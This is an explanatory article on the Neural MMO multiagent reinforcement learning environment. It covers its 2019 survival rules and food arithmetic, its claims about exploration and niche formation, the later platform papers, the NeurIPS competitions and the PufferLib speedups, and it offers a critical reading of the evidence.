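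Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning, a situation absent from Disco103's metalearning. They compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, short training with Disco103 raised the team's return by about 1.07. But the trained agent did slightly worse than before training when paired with the untrained version of its partner, which showed that the partner's learning had hidden the agent's lack of progress.

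## What is Neural MMO, and what behaviour emerged in it?

Neural MMO is a simulated world meant to reproduce, on a small scale, the competition for resources that drove biological evolution. The paper gives the example of cheetahs and gazelles, which each evolved to run faster because the other did. It notes that the multiplayer games in the best-known AI projects of the time, such as Go and Dota 2, had 2 to 12 players and lasted about an hour.

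Neural MMO borrows its rules from massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which many people share a world that keeps running as players come and go. Neural MMO's world doesn't reset when an agent dies. At each time step, called a tick, a new agent appears at the edge of the map if the population is below a fixed cap.

### The rules in 2019

The map is a randomly generated grid of tiles. Forest tiles hold food, stone tiles block movement and lava tiles kill agents. An agent sees a 15×15 square of tiles centred on itself, along with the health, food, water and position of any other agents there. On each tick it can move one tile and make one attack.

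There are three kinds of attack. Melee does 10 damage to a neighbouring agent, which is enough to kill it at once. A ranged attack does 2 damage from up to two tiles away. A mage attack does 1 damage, but it reaches three tiles and freezes the target for two ticks. The attacker steals one point of food and water for each point of damage. New agents are immune for their first 15 ticks, so that others can't wait at the edge to kill them.

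### Eight forest tiles per agent

An agent starts with 32 food, 32 water and 10 health, and uses one food and one water per tick. If it does nothing, both run out after 32 ticks. It then loses two health per tick, one from hunger and one from thirst, and dies after about 37 ticks. An agent that found water but no food would last about 42 ticks.

Water never runs out, but food does. When an agent steps onto a forest tile, it gains 5 food and the tile turns to scrub. The scrub has a 2.5% chance of growing back on each tick, which takes 1/0.025 = 40 ticks on average. Even if an agent always came back at the moment the forest regrew, one tile could supply only

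5 food / 40 ticks = 0.125 food per tick

An agent that lives on forest food alone therefore needs at least 1/0.125 = 8 tiles to itself.

A single agent can often find the eight forest tiles it needs among the 225 it sees. Sixteen agents need 128 forest tiles between them, and 128 agents need 1,024, or 16% of an 80×80 map like the examples in the paper. Fighting doesn't help overall, because it only moves food from one agent to another. In a crowded world the forest near the edges is soon bare, and agents that stay there starve. This gives agents a reason to explore, even though they get no reward for exploring itself.

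### Rewarding survival

An agent's only reward is 1 for each tick it stays alive. With the discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lived for ever would have a return of 100, while the idle agent that dies after 37 ticks gets about 31. Training also worked without discounting but was less stable.

The networks had only 50,000 to 100,000 weights and learned by policy gradient. The team tested the system with up to 100 million agent lifetimes, which took a week on 100 processor cores.

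Ideally, each agent would have its own network, just as each human player has their own mind. But the experience needed grows in proportion to the number of networks, so the team let groups of up to 16 agents share one set of weights and called each group a population, or species.

### Merging the servers

Measuring skill in this world is difficult because an agent's lifetime depends on its neighbours. A good forager among other good foragers may die sooner than a poor one in an empty world. The researchers borrowed a solution from commercial MMOs, which sometimes merge several servers into one. They trained agents in separate experiments, put agents from two experiments into the same world, and compared how long each side survived.

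The researchers ran four experiments, each in 100 worlds at once, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 populations and caps of 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents. In the merged worlds, agents from the larger experiment always outlived those from the smaller one. The researchers varied how crowded the merged worlds were and report that agents from small groups did worse even against a similar number of opponents, so unfamiliarity with crowds doesn't fully explain the result.

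The researchers say they gave every population the same number of lifetimes, which is a good answer to the concern that the larger experiments had more training. However, equal numbers of lifetimes don't mean equal numbers of steps if some agents live longer. The researchers also kept the size of each training batch constant and divided it among the populations, so each network in the larger experiments learned from smaller batches. This made training less stable, which should have put the larger experiments at a disadvantage.

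A bigger problem is that the number of agents and the number of populations rose together, so the tournaments can't show whether agents improved because the world was more crowded or because they met networks different from their own. Later tests varied the two numbers separately, but measured where agents went rather than how well they survived.

### Exploration and niches

The researchers ran these tests on a single fixed map, since random maps also encourage exploration. With more agents, more of the map was covered. According to the paper, agents learned to explore only because others were present, which fits the arithmetic above. However, total coverage is hard to interpret, because a hundred agents would cover more ground than ten even if each one behaved the same way, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for this.

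The effect was also much weaker on random maps, where groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents all explored adequately. The researchers concluded that learning a robust way to survive was probably harder than covering the map.

In the other test, the researchers changed the number of populations. One population tended to make a single path deep into the map, while eight populations made many shorter paths in different areas. They call this niche formation and explain that agents can't out-compete others with the same weights, so each population looks for an area with enough food to support it. OpenAI added that researchers at DeepMind had independently seen similar effects.

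The evidence for niches is a set of coloured maps. The paper does not measure how much the territories overlap or report how often the pattern appeared in repeated runs. Chance is a simpler possible explanation, because eight networks that start from different random weights might settle on different routes even if the populations never met. The researchers could have tested this by training each population alone on the same map and then overlaying the paths. If these paths overlapped more than those of populations trained together, competition would be the likely cause, but the paper does not make this comparison.

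The niches were also purely geographical. The researchers expected that populations might specialise in ways of fighting too, but their maps became noisy when agents had mixed incentives to fight. They acknowledge that the maps are clear only when meeting other agents is a disadvantage.

### How agents respond to one another

The researchers also tested how a neighbour's position affected an agent's value function, its estimate of how long it will survive. They placed an agent at the centre of an imaginary piece of map, put a second agent on each visible tile in turn, and recorded the first agent's estimate each time. After a few minutes of training, the resulting pictures looked like a bull's-eye, with lower values when the other agent was close.

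In a preliminary version where agents chose their own targets, small squares of high value appeared around the centre of the maps. The squares matched the ranges of the attacks, so the networks apparently predicted higher value when a neighbour was close enough to attack. These maps are good evidence that the networks took other agents into account. But they show predictions about hypothetical situations, and an agent's actual movements could be less sensitive to its neighbours.

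The designers' choices partly shaped this behaviour. They made melee "intentionally overpowered" to check that agents would learn to use it, and because the first to strike wins, it makes sense to keep a distance. In the main combat experiments, the program also aimed every attack at the agent with the lowest health, so the agents learned how to move and which attack to use, but not whom to fight.

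### "A curriculum magnifier"

The researchers expected some readers to accuse them of choosing an environment that would give interesting results, and they reply that game designers do the same. They call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". It can make a rich world more demanding but can't add much to a poor one. They compare environments to climates, noting that a jungle produces more species than a desert, although animals compete in both.

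This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it limits what the experiments can show about competition in general. If food grew back at once, one forest tile would feed an agent indefinitely, and crowding might have little effect on exploration. The team could have tested the claim by repeating the experiments with a different food supply or melee strength, both of which users can set in a configuration file.

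### A second test of exploration

The team returned to exploration two years later. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, trained agents for one day in worlds with caps of 4, 32 and 256, this time without combat. They also reported numbers:

| Cap during training | Average lifetime (ticks) | Average distance from starting point (tiles) |
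|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Distance per agent is a better measure than total coverage because it doesn't rise automatically with the number of agents. It doubled between the smallest and largest caps. Part of the increase may reflect longer lives, since an agent that survives two and a half times as long has more time to walk. The table also doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated runs. Still, it supports the 2019 claim about exploration better than the original maps do.

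In the same paper, agents in a richer version of the world learned skills in a regular order. First they learned to forage and explore, then to fight each other, and finally to attack weak computer-controlled characters that drop armour. The only reward was a penalty for dying. Average lifetime fell once agents learned to fight, because their opponents had become more dangerous, so shorter lifetimes didn't mean that the agents were getting worse.

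Cooperation was less impressive. The researchers put agents in teams of four with shared rewards, but the agents didn't learn anything significant until the researchers prevented attacks on teammates and added a reward for attacking others. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs. The agents also weren't especially good at survival. On the largest maps, trained foragers lasted 356 ticks on average, while a hand-written foraging program lasted 3,224.

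### From survival to tasks

Suarez and colleagues report that Isola resumed advising the project after it moved to MIT. He also co-authored the later platform papers and two papers on competitions.

One of these competitions kept survival as the only goal. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between 16 teams of eight agents, in a world that now had equipment, professions and a market. The competition drew more than 1,600 submissions, but only three entrants consistently beat the stronger set of built-in opponents. The organisers were surprised to see some human-like trading.

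Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) were more critical in *Neural MMO 2.0*, writing that even the best entries to the most recent competition hadn't learned to use all of the game's systems, and that specialisation within teams "remained limited". They thought the likely cause was the survival goal, which was so broad that it always favoured a few dominant strategies. This qualifies the 2019 results, because although populations may spread out over a map when survival is the only reward, the same reward did little to make agents take up different roles.

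Version 2.0 therefore let researchers set tasks. A short piece of code checks a condition in the game, such as whether an agent has a full set of armour, and returns a number from 0 to 1 showing how close the agent is to meeting it. Researchers can use this number as a reward, so that an agent learns from partial progress. They can also give different agents different tasks, and test agents on tasks not seen in training.

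The next competition used this system. In *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model turned each task's code into a list of numbers, which the agent's network received as input. The competition had 1,297 training tasks and 63 harder test tasks. The organisers' baseline, trained with PPO, completed 6.4% of its test tasks in the final round. The two winning entries completed about 25% after eight hours of training on a single graphics card.

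The winners, Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, made mostly simple changes and kept PPO almost as it was. They rescaled the network's inputs, trained on 1,280 maps, and removed two of the three optional bonus rewards. They also stopped ending games early, because agents had been missing the rewards for difficult tasks late in the game. The more elaborate networks they tried brought no significant improvement.

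In his doctoral thesis, also called *Neural MMO*, Suarez writes that the project's "largest discovery" was how far standard reinforcement learning methods can go on complex tasks with limited computing power. The competition partly supports this, since careful use of an existing algorithm quadrupled the score. But even the winners failed about three-quarters of the test tasks, and it isn't clear how many more they would have completed with longer training. Submissions whose agents lived longer on average still tended to complete more tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings across 86 submissions.

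In 2024, Choe, Sullivan and Suárez released Meta MMO, a collection of smaller games built on Neural MMO, and trained a single network to play several of them.

### Neural MMO 3

Suarez wrote the early versions in Python, which is convenient but slow. Version 1 processed about 800 to 1,000 agent steps per second on one processor core, and version 2.0 about 3,000. He wrote Neural MMO 3 in C, as part of the open-source project PufferLib. Suarez (2025) reports in *PufferLib 2.0* that Neural MMO 3 supports hundreds to thousands of agents and runs at over a million steps per second on one core, more than 300 times as fast as its predecessor.

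Training has also sped up. In 2021, one graphics card and 32 processor cores could train on a billion observations in a few days. In the largest experiment that Suarez reports, Neural MMO 3 agents trained for 640 billion steps in three days and eight hours on six graphics cards. That is about 2.2 million steps per second, or roughly 12,000 years of play at the speed of a human game. The networks remain small by current standards, with two to three million weights according to PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*.

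PufferLib has since moved further from Python. For version 5.0, PufferAI, the company behind it, rewrote the training system in about 10,000 lines of code for Nvidia graphics cards. It also dropped support for third-party environments because they were over 100 times slower.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Experiments that took a week in 2019 should now be quick to repeat many times, and the missing comparison for niche formation should be quick to run too. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Researchers still cite Neural MMO and plan to build on it, but they now study other questions.

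*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) introduces a new simulated world and argues that Neural MMO is of limited use for studying how populations grow and shrink, because it has a fixed population cap and no inheritance between generations. The 2019 version does lack inheritance of the kind natural selection relies on. When an agent died, the program chose its replacement's species at random, so a successful species left no more descendants than a failing one. The agents' neural networks improved through gradient descent instead.

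*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a version of Neural MMO that would fill part of this gap. Agents could reproduce, and as food became scarce they would have to choose between helping close relatives and more distant ones. The proposed experiment has no results yet.

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) is the study closest to the niche claim, though it doesn't use Neural MMO. In it, groups of learners competed on data from six real-world domains. Competition alone produced some specialisation, with an average score of 0.329 on a specialisation index, significantly higher than random baselines. Adding a bonus for keeping to a niche more than doubled the average, to 0.747.
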